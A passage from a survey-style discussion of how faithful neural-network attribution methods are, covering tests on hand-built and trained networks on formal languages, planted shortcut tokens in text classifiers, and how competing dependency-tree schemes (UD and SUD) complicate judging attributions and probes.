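Hao applied five attribution methods to these networks:

- *Occlusion* replaces a symbol's vector with zeros and records the change in the output.
- *Saliency* takes the gradient of the output with respect to the symbol's vector and adds up the entries.
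- *Gradient × input* multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the input before adding.
- *Integrated Gradients* was run with a baseline of zeros.
- *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that produced it.

The string aacb contains the subsequence ab twice, so Hao expected both a's and the b to get credit, and the c to get none. On the counting network, occlusion and gradient × input gave the a's zero, because removing one a leaves the other to pair with the b. The same problem arose with "tedious, boring film", where either adjective alone was enough. The zero for the first a is correct if it means that the output is the same without this letter, but wrong if it means that the letter is irrelevant.

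On the automaton network, saliency, gradient × input and LRP gave credit only to the final b. Occlusion replaces a letter with a vector of zeros, which writes nothing to memory. Because this network clears its memory at every step, occluding a letter returns it to its starting state and erases everything before that letter. A letter therefore gets a nonzero score exactly when the network's answer for the letters after it differs from its answer for the whole string. After the first a comes "acb", which still contains ab, so the first a scores zero. After the second a comes "cb", and after the c comes "b". Neither contains a listed pair, so the second a and the irrelevant c both get credit.

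This failure comes from the baseline, a zero vector that doesn't represent any letter. The two networks respond to it differently. If we instead deleted letters and closed the gap, both networks would receive ordinary strings, for which their outputs are always the same.

Hao also compared the methods by repeatedly removing the letter with the highest score, recomputing the scores each time, until no listed pair remained. A good method should need few removals. The figures are the average percentage of each string removed, over 100 random strings:

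| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random removal | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated Gradients came close to the best possible result on the counting network but did only about as well as random removal on the automaton. The two networks give identical answers, so nobody could have predicted this difference from their answers. As Hao points out, we don't know what kind of computation a trained network performs, so we can't tell whether a given method suits it.

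Some of the failures have mundane causes. In the task of comparing a's with b's, saliency gave every symbol a score of zero because it added the gradient's two entries, which were equal and opposite. Taking absolute values first would have prevented this. On the bracket network, all three gradient methods gave only zeros because Hao's weights push the network's units to the flat ends of their response curves, where gradients are almost zero. LRP had a related problem when a string began with equal numbers of a's and b's, which brings the running total back to zero. It often gave that whole stretch a score of zero. This happened in 6.5% of test strings when the gates were soft enough for 99.8% accuracy, and in 92.3% with much sharper gates. The results show that the methods *can* fail on a transparent network, but they are weaker evidence of how often the methods fail on trained networks,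 which may be less extreme.

### Same function, different mechanism

An explanation of the mechanism could reasonably treat the second a in aacb differently for the counting network and the automaton. The counting network raises a count from 1 to 2 when it reads that letter, while an automaton only needs to remember that it has seen an a, so the second one changes nothing. But the two networks always give the same answers, so under the model assumption described earlier, giving them different explanations would prove a method unfaithful.

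Hao's expected scores come from the task and are the same for both networks, so they don't reflect this difference. The hand-written weights guarantee that each network responds to the relevant letters, but they don't determine how much credit each letter deserves.

If we could identify the mechanism a network uses, we might be able to settle whether an explanation is faithful by scoring it against that mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a trained network has a single mechanism to find. They worked in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm inside a network, and chose networks small enough that they could check a very large number of candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

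They first ran every circuit (a subset of the network's neurons and connections) on its own and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activity, and found 45,543 in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that behave like the algorithm's intermediate steps when someone changes their values. This search found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

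As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts depend on a fairly lenient standard. A circuit passes if it gives the right outputs when run alone, even if the full network would work just as well without it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it might help to also require a causal reason for leaving out the other parts, but they doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough. They accept that large language models may differ from their toy networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why. One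 could also reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets us predict and control the network.

This problem affects removal-based attributions less than mechanistic explanations. Once we fix the baseline and the formula, the score depends only on the network's outputs, so it has one correct value even if many algorithms fit the network's internal computation. But if we take a high score for a pair of words to mean that the network combines them at some step, we are making a claim about the mechanism, and there may be no single fact that determines whether it is true.

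### Training on languages with known rules

Jumelet and Zuidema use trained networks in their grey-box tests, which score pairs of symbols. They generated strings from a formal grammar, made a slightly corrupted copy of each, and trained a network to tell the two kinds apart until it made no mistakes on the training strings or held-out ones. The networks had only one layer and 20 hidden units. The published results are for LSTMs, and transformers gave similar ones.

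There were three languages:

- In the *Identity Rule* language, the first two symbols are the same and the rest are random, as in aabcb. A corruption changes one of the first two, giving for example cabcb.
- *Dyck-2* is the language of properly nested round and square brackets, such as ([]). A corruption changes one bracket into any other.
- The *palindrome* language mirrors the first half of the string in the second half, with capital letters for the mirrored symbols, as in abBA.

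The reference structure is the set of pairs that the grammar links: the first two symbols, each bracket and its partner, or each letter and its mirror image. To score a method against these pairs, Jumelet and Zuidema introduced the Average Relative Rank:

$$\text{ARR}(\Gamma,\mathcal{I}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{I}} \frac{R(\Gamma_i)_j}{N-1}.$$

$\Gamma$ is the table of interaction scores for a string of $N$ symbols, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of linked pairs. For each linked pair $(i, j)$, we rank the entries in symbol $i$'s row from 0 for the lowest to $N-1$ for the highest, then divide $j$'s rank by $N-1$. If the interaction between the outer brackets of ([]) ranks highest in its row, the pair scores 3/3 = 1. If it ranks one place lower, the pair scores 2/3.

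Jumelet and Zuidema put chance at around 0.5, but the exact figure depends on where each symbol's entry for itself ranks in its row. The row must include that entry, because ranks from 0 to $N-1$ require $N$ entries. If it always came last, random scores would average $N/(2(N-1))$, which is 0.53 for 20 symbols but 0.67 for four.

ARR also ignores rows that contain no linked pair. In the Identity Rule language, a large spurious interaction between the fifth and sixth symbols would not lower the score. A score of 1 in this language therefore shows only that neither of the first two symbols interacted more strongly with any other symbol. Jumelet and Zuidema take it to mean that the first two symbols had the strongest interaction of all, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports.

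These are the results for the Identity Rule:

| Method | Zero vector | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| STII | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SII | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The last two columns use expected baselines drawn from strings of the stated kind. The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, reached 0.93.

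Archipelago's two extremes make sense because it scores a pair by keeping it and replacing everything else. Putting the opening "aa" into a corrupted string such as "cb…" makes the string well-formed, so the output jumps. A string such as "bb…" is already well-formed, so the pair appears to have no effect there.

Dyck-2 was harder. For this language, Jumelet and Zuidema added a baseline that swaps each bracket for the same kind of bracket in the other shape, so that ( becomes [ and ] becomes ):

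| Method | Zero vector | Swapped shape | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings | Joint draw | Observational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.884 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| SII | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.895 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| STII | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.820 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | 0.554 | – | – |

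"Joint draw" is the interventional baseline that samples all the missing symbols together. Sampling them one at a time gave 0.82 to 0.91. The Hessian, which did very well on the Identity Rule, fell to 0.413.

Group ablation, SII and STII all scored 1.000 on palindromes with the joint draw and at least 0.999 with well-formed strings. With zero vectors, the three methods scored between 0.450 and 0.472, slightly worse than guessing. At best, Archipelago scored 0.717 and Integrated Hessians scored 0.693.

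SII, STII and group ablation worked with more baselines and on more of the languages than Archipelago and Integrated Hessians did. Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail to recover the correct interactions is too strong. Each reached 1.00 on the Identity Rule with one of the baselines, and the 0.837 for Integrated Hessians on Dyck-2 beats every other method's result with a zero vector.

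The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of method. The swap that gave perfect scores on Dyck-2 changes every bracket while keeping the nesting intact, and its designers could construct it because they knew the grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge that the equivalent for English is unclear.

The observational results are harder to interpret, though they look like a more general solution. To replace the removed symbols, Jumelet and Zuidema generated all strings in the language up to a certain length and sampled from those that share the remaining symbols. If all those strings are well-formed, a perfect classifier accepts them all, so the ranking must come from small differences in its confidence. The ranking may partly reflect how brackets predict one another in the data.

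### Does perfect accuracy reveal the rule?

All these scores are based on the assumption that the trained networks rely on the grammar's rules. Jumelet and Zuidema justify it by the networks' perfect accuracy, which they argue no simpler method would achieve.

The argument works for the Identity Rule. The correct label for a string of two or more symbols depends only on whether the first two are identical, so any network that classifies all such strings correctly has to compare those two symbols, whatever its mechanism.

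For Dyck-2, changing one bracket in a well-formed string doesn't test whether a network has learned nesting, because the change always leaves some shape with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. For example, ([]) might become ([]], which has an unclosed round bracket and an extra closing square bracket. A network could therefore ignore nesting, accept any string whose counts match for each shape, and never make a mistake on this data. It would also accept the badly nested string ([)], but the training and test data would never reveal this error because no single change to a well-formed string can produce ([)]. The same may be true of palindromes. If a corruption changes one letter, a network can detect it by comparing how often each letter occurs in the two halves.

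These networks might well adopt counting as a strategy. Hao cites experiments in which LSTMs naturally learned to use memory units as counters.

The attribution scores themselves give us some evidence about whether this happened. Suppose the network only counts, and we swap one ( for a [. There is now one round opening bracket too few and one square opening bracket too many. Swapping *any* ) or *any* [ elsewhere in the string would restore the balance, and these brackets always make up exactly half of a well-formed string. A pure counter can't distinguish the true partner from the others. With the swap baseline, the partner's score would be tied with those of half the string. Even if that whole group ranked at the top, breaking the ties at random would give an average relative rank of

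$$\frac{3N-2}{4(N-1)},$$

which is 0.83 for four brackets and 0.76 for 20. SII scored 1.000, so the network was almost certainly not a pure counter.

This keeps the experiment usable but makes it partly circular. The experiment was meant to judge the scores against a structure that the network was known to use. If we need SII's scores to establish that the network uses the structure, we can't count SII's agreement with it as an independent success. We would also be marking any method that disagreed with the structure as wrong partly because of SII's scores.

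An easy way to avoid the circularity is to run the network on strings such as ([)] and report how many it rejects. Group ablation with the swap baseline nearly does this, since its scores are the network's outputs on strings with two brackets swapped. But then the evidence about the network comes from its outputs, which the attribution only restates.

In the doctoral thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models*, which reprints the study, Jumelet (2024) repeats the claim about perfect accuracy. However, Jumelet introduces the chapter more cautiously, describing the solutions to such tasks as "less ambiguous" than those in natural language. The counting argument is consistent with that weaker claim.

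### Which way round is the ranking?

The perfect score for group ablation on Dyck-2 is also puzzling because the published formula should give an ARR of 0, not the reported 1.000, if the network outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for others. The formula takes the output for the whole string and subtracts the output with both symbols replaced. With the swap baseline, swapping the outer pair in `([])` gives `[[]]`, which is well-formed, so the pair scores 1 − 1 = 0. Swapping the first two brackets gives `[(])`, which is not well-formed, so they score 1 − 0 = 1. The true partners therefore always get the lowest score in their row. Jumelet's thesis prints the same formula and the same reported value.

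The Identity Rule has the same discrepancy. Replacing the first two symbols with the opening of another well-formed string leaves two identical symbols, so the formula gives zero, but group ablation scored 1.00 with this baseline.

The most likely explanation is that the calculation ranked the pairs in reverse, with the smallest fall in the output first. This does not explain every result. When the baselines are corrupted strings, a reversed ranking would put the linked pair last, but the reported score is a middling 0.53.

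The reversed ranking makes sense on Dyck-2. Any single swap ruins a well-formed string, so all brackets have the same effect separately. With every other bracket present, the interaction $\Delta_{ij}$ is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for partners and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for other pairs, which is the same order as the reversed scores. Words in an English sentence differ in their separate effects, so the reversed ranking would favour pairs whose removal hardly matters, while the printed one would favour pairs of words with large individual effects. Anyone who applies group ablation to English because of the Dyck-2 result needs to know which ranking produced that result.

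### When a network ignores the designed features

The counting shortcut is one case of a general objection to grey-box tests. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that designing the data doesn't determine what a network learns from it, because many models can be equally accurate but use different information. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. In one of the paper's examples, objects at the centre and at the edge of the images were both supposed to matter, but a trained network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. Scoring attributions against the intended features would have penalised a faithful method for leaving out the centre.

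How much this matters depends on whether a second strategy could also fit the data. One could for Dyck-2 but not for the Identity Rule. Showing this difference took an argument about brackets, and a similar argument may be hard to find for more complicated data.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand as well, at a more realistic scale than Hao's. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. It takes an image with several coloured patches on a plain background, counts the pixels of each colour and outputs the most common colour. Every pixel in a patch affects the output equally, so the correct attribution is known for each pixel. A method fails if its $F_1$ score is below 0.5. This score combines the share of the method's credit that goes to relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels it finds.

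Most attribution methods are claimed to work on any model of a certain kind, so a failure on this one network refutes the claim. As with other tests of faithfulness, a pass does not prove it.

Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed only when the baseline matched the images' background, a very dark grey with a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. Both failed with pure black, a common default that looks almost the same. As with the swapped brackets, the methods worked when the person running them already knew what the network treats as neutral. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but was often wrong about whether they counted for or against the answer.

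The same setup also casts doubt on the erasure tests described earlier. Zhang and colleagues added a part to the network that makes it behave unpredictably when an image contains a colour outside the designed set, to imitate a trained network on unfamiliar input. They then used three erasure tests to rank the attribution methods and compared each ranking with the one based on the known correct answer. Without the extra part, the rank correlations were already imperfect, at 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. With it, they fell to 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65, so one test's ranking had almost no relation to the correct one. These networks process images and contain no attention layers, so the results don't show how large the effect would be in a language model.

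### Planting a shortcut in real text

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) added known structure to ordinary language data. The paper was motivated by the needs of a developer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on something it shouldn't. In one film-review example, four methods explain the same BERT prediction. One gives "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two give it the lowest, and one puts it in the middle. A developer who suspected the model of reacting to actors' names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

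So they planted a shortcut and checked which methods found it. They took film reviews and Wikipedia comments, inserted invented tokens into copies of some texts, and let those tokens determine the label. The modified datasets were 20% larger than the originals. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- A *single token* gives the label, whatever the text says.
- A *token in context* gives the label only if another special token is also present.
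- An *ordered pair* gives one label if token #0 comes before #1 and the other label if #1 comes first.

Bastings and colleagues checked that the models had learned these rules. They tested each model on texts that all contained the shortcut and required nearly perfect accuracy. They also trained a second model on the original data and required it to do no better than chance on the same texts, to show that nothing else in them predicted the label. BERT and an LSTM scored at least 99.7% on every shortcut test set, and the models trained without shortcuts scored 50%. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the models trained with shortcuts could still classify real text.

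A good method should rank the shortcut tokens highest. Bastings and colleagues measured the share of the top $k$ tokens that belong to the shortcut, where $k$ is the number of shortcut tokens, and how far down the ranking one must go to find them all. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Details that papers often treat as minor made a significant difference, such as how to turn a gradient vector into one number, whether to explain the probability or the raw score behind it, and which baseline to use.

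These checks answer much of the Rashomon objection for the single-token shortcut, because the label depends on one token and can't be predicted any other way. For the two-token shortcuts, they leave a gap like the one in Dyck-2. Every text in the ordered-pair test set contains both tokens, so a model that checked only which one came first would score 100%. Every text in the token-in-context test set contains the required context token, so a model could ignore it. The training data discourage this, since Bastings and colleagues also inserted one of the two tokens on its own into some ordinary texts and left the labels unchanged. But the two accuracy checks would not detect a model that relied on only one of the tokens, and a faithful method would then get a lower score for leaving out the other. Testing the models on texts with just one of the tokens would close this gap.

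The planted tokens also let us test attribution methods only on texts that contain them. When the same BERT model processes an ordinary review, nobody knows which words it relies on, and a method that reliably finds an invented token might still miss a combination of common words.

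## Why does natural language offer no single correct structure?

The designers of an artificial language know its structure because they wrote the rules. For an English sentence, the closest substitute is a linguist's analysis. Few linguists doubt that sentences have a hierarchical structure, but they describe it in several ways, and their analyses often link different pairs of words. Some sentences also have two meanings, each with its own structure.

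### Several structures in one sentence

We can describe the structure of "the dog has chased the cat from the room" in several ways. We can divide it into *constituents*, phrases that may contain smaller phrases. "The room" is part of "from the room", which most textbooks treat as part of "chased the cat from the room". We can also link each word to its parent in a dependency tree, or record the *predicate-argument structure*, meaning who did what to whom.

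Grammar and predicate-argument structure often differ. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) compares "John gave Mary a book" with "Mary was given a book by John". Mary is the subject of only the second sentence, but she receives the book in both.

The two structures can also group words differently. In *Improving Surface-syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD)*, Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues discuss the sentence "he wants to run". A dependency tree allows each word only one parent, so "he", as the subject of "wants", can't also be linked to "run". The predicate-argument structure links "he" to both verbs, because he is the one who would run. A model that had to work out who might run would have good reason to combine these two words, even though the tree doesn't link them directly.

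Idioms cause a different kind of mismatch. In "he bought heaven knows what", another example from the same paper, the last three words follow ordinary grammar, with "heaven" as the subject of "knows". But together they function as a single pronoun, the object of "bought".

Syntax trees barely show two further kinds of structure, reference and information structure. In "the dog chased the cat because it had stolen a fish", a reader connects "it" to "the cat", but a dependency tree attaches "it" to "stolen". Information structure concerns what is already known and what is new. "The dog chased the cat" can answer "what did the dog chase?" or "which animal chased the cat?", with the same words and the same tree but a different emphasis. English speakers often mark this emphasis with stress, which ordinary writing doesn't show. *Starting a new treebank?* (Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues, 2021)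 points out that Wolof, a West African language, has different auxiliary verbs for putting the focus on the subject, on another part of the sentence or on the verb itself.

These descriptions are compatible, since each captures something true about the sentence. A model that predicts the next word could benefit from all of them, and different tasks might depend on different ones.

### One sentence, two meanings

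Even a linguist who uses only one kind of structure may have to choose between two analyses. In "she saw the man with the telescope", she may have looked through the telescope, or the man may have been carrying it. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, treat such sentences as some of the clearest evidence that hierarchical structure exists, because the same words in the same order have two meanings.

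If we make "telescope" the main word of its phrase, the two dependency trees differ in only one link, which can change who holds the telescope. The parent of "telescope" is "saw" in one reading and "man" in the other.

Human readers can usually tell from context which meaning is intended. For a model, we would also need to know which reading it used, if it used one at all. A sentiment classifier could give the sentence the same score under either reading without distinguishing between them.

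Most readers overlook this kind of ambiguity when one meaning is much more likely. Kulmizev and Nivre note that in "the dog chased the cat from the room", the phrase "from the room" could describe the cat, as in "the cat from the flat upstairs". From here on, we will read the phrase as describing where the dog chased the cat from.

### Two trees for the same reading

Even when the meaning of a sentence is settled, it can have more than one tree. Universal Dependencies (UD) is a collaborative project that annotates text in many languages with dependency trees under one set of guidelines. Researchers who study language models often use these *treebanks*, or collections of annotated sentences. *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies* (Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues, 2018) proposed an alternative scheme, SUD, for the same sentences.

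The two schemes disagree mainly about function words, such as prepositions and auxiliary verbs. UD gives priority to content words, such as nouns and main verbs, so that trees for different languages look alike. Kulmizev and Nivre translate "from the room" into Finnish as the single word "huoneesta", whose ending means "from". UD attaches "room" directly to "chased", just as it attaches "huoneesta" to the Finnish verb, and treats "from" as a marker on "room".

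In SUD, the main word of a phrase is the one that determines where the phrase can go. "Mary slept" is a sentence and "to Mary slept" is not, so "Mary" and "to Mary" fit in different places. Gerdes and colleagues conclude that "Mary" can't be the main word of "to Mary", so they choose "to". By similar reasoning, an auxiliary is the parent of the main verb. The subject also attaches to the auxiliary instead of the main verb, because the two agree in many languages ("the dog has", "the dogs have"), while the object stays with the main verb.

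Applying both sets of rules to our sentence gives these parents:

| Word | Parent in UD | Parent in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| the | dog | dog |
| dog | chased | has |
| has | chased | none (root) |
| chased | none (root) | has |
| the | cat | cat |
| cat | chased | chased |
| from | room | chased |
| the | room | room |
| room | chased | from |

Five of the nine words have different parents in UD and SUD: "dog", "has", "chased", "from" and "room". If we ignore which end of a link is the parent, only two of the eight links differ. UD connects "dog" to "chased", while SUD connects "dog" to "has". UD connects "chased" to "room", while SUD connects "chased" to "from". Both schemes link "has" with "chased" and "from" with "room", but in opposite directions.

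In 2018, Gerdes and colleagues attached all modifiers to the auxiliary for simplicity, which would put "from" under "has" if we count its phrase as a modifier. Their later conversion rules attach modifiers by word order instead. Five parents and two undirected links differ under either version.

Researchers commonly compare trees by the *unlabelled attachment score* (UAS), the percentage of words with the correct parent. The SUD tree would score 44% against the UD tree, although it contains no mistake by its own rules. It would score 75% if we ignored the direction of the links. One short sentence is not enough to estimate the typical size of the gap, but it shows that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad analysis.

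The trees also differ in height, which is the number of links on the longest path down from the root. The UD tree has a height of 2, since every word is at most two links below "chased". The SUD tree has a height of 4, because its longest path runs from "has" through "chased", "from" and "room" to the last "the".

### What conversion loses

Kulmizev and Nivre say that conversion between theoretical frameworks is usually "heuristic and lossy", so strictly speaking the representations aren't commensurable. The choice between analyses would matter much less if we could translate any of them into any other without loss.

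One reason is that an analysis can leave out a distinction that another requires. In "I would have left", an example from Gerdes and colleagues' 2021 paper, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) makes "would" the parent of "have" and "have" the parent of "left". Universal Dependencies (UD) makes both auxiliaries depend directly on "left", because its *Syntax* guidelines forbid one auxiliary to depend on another. The UD tree therefore doesn't record which auxiliary ranks higher.

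A program that converts UD to SUD has to guess how function words rank. The usual rule ranks the one closest to the main verb lowest. This works for "would have left" but fails for some Wolof sentences, where the closest auxiliary ranks highest.

Coordination can lose information in the same way. In "good food and coffee with a nice atmosphere", UD attaches "good" to "food" whether or not the coffee is good too. SUD lets the annotator mark whether both nouns share the adjective, but a converter starting from the UD tree has to infer this.

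However, converting between UD and SUD loses little information. When Gerdes and colleagues converted a French treebank from UD to SUD and back, only 90 of its 400,220 links (0.02%) changed. When they started and ended with SUD instead, 6,231 links (1.56%) changed. They attribute 82% of those changes to idioms, whose internal structure UD flattens.

An earlier test converted 122 treebanks in many languages from UD to another format and back. The median UAS between the original and the result was 98.8%, and the lowest was 85.0%, for Yoruba. These tests can miss an error if both conversions leave a link unchanged when it should have changed.

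A converter can recover one tree from the other even when the two are quite different, so a successful round trip doesn't show that they are similar. SUD is also an unusually easy case, because its designers built it to be convertible. Converting between dependency trees and constituency trees is harder. In the UD tree, "chased" has four direct dependents, "dog", "has", "cat" and "room". The tree doesn't show whether the verb forms a phrase with its object before the subject joins them, so a converter to constituents has to add that information. A converter from constituents to dependencies has to pick the main word of every phrase, and UD and SUD have different rules for that choice.

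### Which trees can we find inside a model?

Testing which tree a language model represents might settle the choice empirically. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) tried this in 13 languages, using a version of BERT trained on 104 languages and a separate version of ELMo, an earlier LSTM-based model, for each language.

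Their *structural probe*, which they adapted from earlier work, assumes that words close together in a tree also have similar vectors inside the model, once we disregard everything unrelated to syntax. Let $\mathbf{h}_i$ be the model's vector for word $i$, and let $d_T(i,j)$ be the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the annotated tree. Training looks for a matrix $B$ that makes

$$\lVert B(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_T(i,j)$$

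for as many pairs as possible. In our sentence, the target for "dog" and "room" would be 2 in UD and 4 in SUD.

Distances alone don't show which of two linked words is the parent. A second matrix is therefore trained so that the squared length of each transformed vector matches the word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the root. Kulmizev and colleagues made the shallowest word the root, allowed links only from shallower words to deeper ones, and chose the tree with the smallest total distance. They did this once with UD trees as the target and once with SUD trees, and measured UAS on new sentences.

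On average, the probe recovered UD trees more accurately. For BERT, the advantage was 3 points of UAS in the seventh of its 12 layers and 4 points when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. The probe also recovered UD trees more accurately from ELMo when it used the weighted average. Cutting every treebank to the size of the smallest left the difference almost unchanged.

The preference varied a great deal between languages. These are the average tree heights for some of them, with the percentage of words that are prepositions or postpositions:

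| Language | Prepositions and postpositions | UD height | SUD height | Result for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25% | 4.40 | 8.18 | strongly favours UD |
| Italian | 14% | 4.21 | 6.28 | strongly favours UD |
| Chinese | 5% | 4.30 | 6.56 | favours UD |
| Korean | 2% | 3.86 | 4.07 | no clear preference |
| Finnish | 2% | 3.42 | 4.22 | slightly favours SUD, or neither |
| Turkish | 3% | 3.01 | 3.37 | favours SUD, or neither |
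| Basque | 2% | 3.49 | 4.18 | favours SUD |

In the best layers for Japanese and Italian, the advantage for UD was 10 points or more. The entries for Finnish and Turkish are vague because the paper describes these languages inconsistently. Its results section lists Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish as exceptions that lean towards SUD, especially in the earliest and latest layers. Its conclusion lists only Basque as an exception and describes the other two as having no clear preference. The paper also gives BERT scores for Turkish of 52 and 43, apparently for UD and SUD, which fit neither description.

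Kulmizev and colleagues tested whether SUD trees are harder to learn by training full parsers on both schemes, adjusting BERT's own weights. The parsers reached an average UAS of 89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the type of each link also had to be correct, SUD was slightly ahead, at 86.8 against 86.5.

Tree shape predicted the probe's preference much better. The more the average tree height increased from UD to SUD, the more the probe favored UD, with a correlation of 0.82 across languages. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that lower trees largely explain the preference. Languages that rely on word endings instead of separate function words have similar trees in both schemes, so the probe has little basis for preferring either.

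This makes it hard to say that BERT itself prefers UD. The probe can only stretch and combine the directions in BERT's vectors, and it has to fit distances and depths that are larger in a taller tree. A parser that can adjust BERT doesn't have these limits. The preference could therefore come from how well the trees suit the probe. Kulmizev and Nivre later offered a similar interpretation, attributing the preference to a mix of tree shape, the choice of probe, how the treebanks divide text into words, and word endings.

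### Descriptions of meaning

The choice of scheme also affects what researchers find when they look for meaning. Kuznetsov and Gurevych used three schemes for labelling who does what in a sentence. PropBank gives numbered roles to a verb's participants and stays close to syntax. VerbNet uses about 30 general roles, such as Agent, and groups verbs that behave alike. FrameNet groups words by the situation they describe, with roles such as Buyer and Seller for a purchase.

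They trained small classifiers to predict these roles from the layers of multilingual BERT and let each classifier learn how much weight to give each layer. The English sentences were the same for all three schemes, so differences in the text could not explain the results. For the participants, such as the buyer, the classifiers relied mostly on layers also useful for finding dependency relations. For the verb, the PropBank classifier again relied on layers associated with syntax, while the VerbNet and FrameNet classifiers relied on layers with more information about individual words.

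In German, the PropBank classifier behaved more like the other two. Kuznetsov and Gurevych suspect this is because the German PropBank labels were converted semi-automatically from FrameNet annotations. If they are right, the way a set of labels was made can influence where in a model a researcher seems to find meaning.

### Larger and newer models

BERT and ELMo are from 2018. Two more recent studies covered more models and addressed somewhat different questions. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) probed 13 language models. At the models' best layers, the probes recovered 56% to 67% of the undirected links in English UD trees.

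The paper then looked for signs of *phases*, which in Noam Chomsky's minimalist theory are stretches of a sentence that the grammar completes as units. It measured an effect involving the subject and verb within a clause, and in all 13 models the effect had one sign for finite clauses, whose verbs have a tense, and the opposite sign for infinitival clauses, which have verbs such as "to leave". If the paper's interpretation is right, the models represent distinctions from a theory other than the one behind UD, and one tree per sentence would not be enough to describe what they represent.

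Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether probe results predict how well a model handles grammar. They compared 32 models on targeted syntactic tests, which typically check whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a slightly altered one. In Kulmizev and Nivre's example, a model should prefer "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" to the same sentence with "is". Agarwal and colleagues found that the syntactic features recovered by probing did not predict the models' results on these tests. We therefore can't identify the tree a model uses just by finding the one a probe recovers best.

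### How much do the trees have in common?

This doesn't make every structure equally good. The SUD project presents its scheme as an alternative to UD, not a competitor, and says that most differences between the two are regular and predictable. Kulmizev and colleagues count subject and object among the relations on which the schemes agree. They are right in the sense that the dog is the subject and the cat is the object in both schemes, even though SUD attaches "dog" to a different word than UD does.

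Changing the scheme alters groups of words less than it alters individual links. A group here is a word together with everything below it in the tree. The UD tree for our sentence has four groups of more than one word: "the dog", "the cat", "from the room" and the whole sentence. The SUD tree has the same four, plus "the room" and "chased the cat from the room". The SUD tree divides the sentence more finely, but no group in one tree partly overlaps a group in the other.

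The links are less secure than the comparison of UD with SUD suggests. Both schemes make "dog" the parent of "the", but Gerdes and colleagues acknowledge that the case for this is less clear-cut, and some linguists make "the" the parent of "dog". If we reverse these links in the SUD tree, "has" connects to the first "the" instead of to "dog", "chased" to the second "the" instead of to "cat", and "from" to the third "the" instead of to "room". All three trees then share the four groups but only four of the eight links, each between neighbouring words: "the" with "dog", "has" with "chased", "the" with "cat" and "the" with "room".

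The readings of an ambiguous sentence also remain distinct in any reasonable scheme. UD attaches "telescope" to either "saw" or "man", SUD attaches "with" to one of those same words, and a constituent analysis places "with the telescope" in a different phrase for each reading. So if an experiment showed that a model connects the telescope to the seeing, the finding would not depend on the formalism. But a finding that a model connects "dog" to "chased" more strongly than to "has" would match UD and contradict SUD, so the choice of tree would decide whether the model appeared to follow the grammar.

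Kulmizev and Nivre recommend methods that don't presuppose a particular representation when other things are equal, but they would keep the methods that do, as long as researchers stay critical of them. They also warn that automatic parsers add their own mistakes, which could affect Jumelet and Zuidema's results because their English trees came from a parser. As a precaution, anyone who scores attributions against a dependency tree can easily repeat the comparison with a second scheme, because software can convert UD trees to SUD automatically. If the ranking of two attribution methods changed with the scheme, it would be poor evidence of which method is more faithful to the model.

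## What happened when the tested methods were applied to a real language model?

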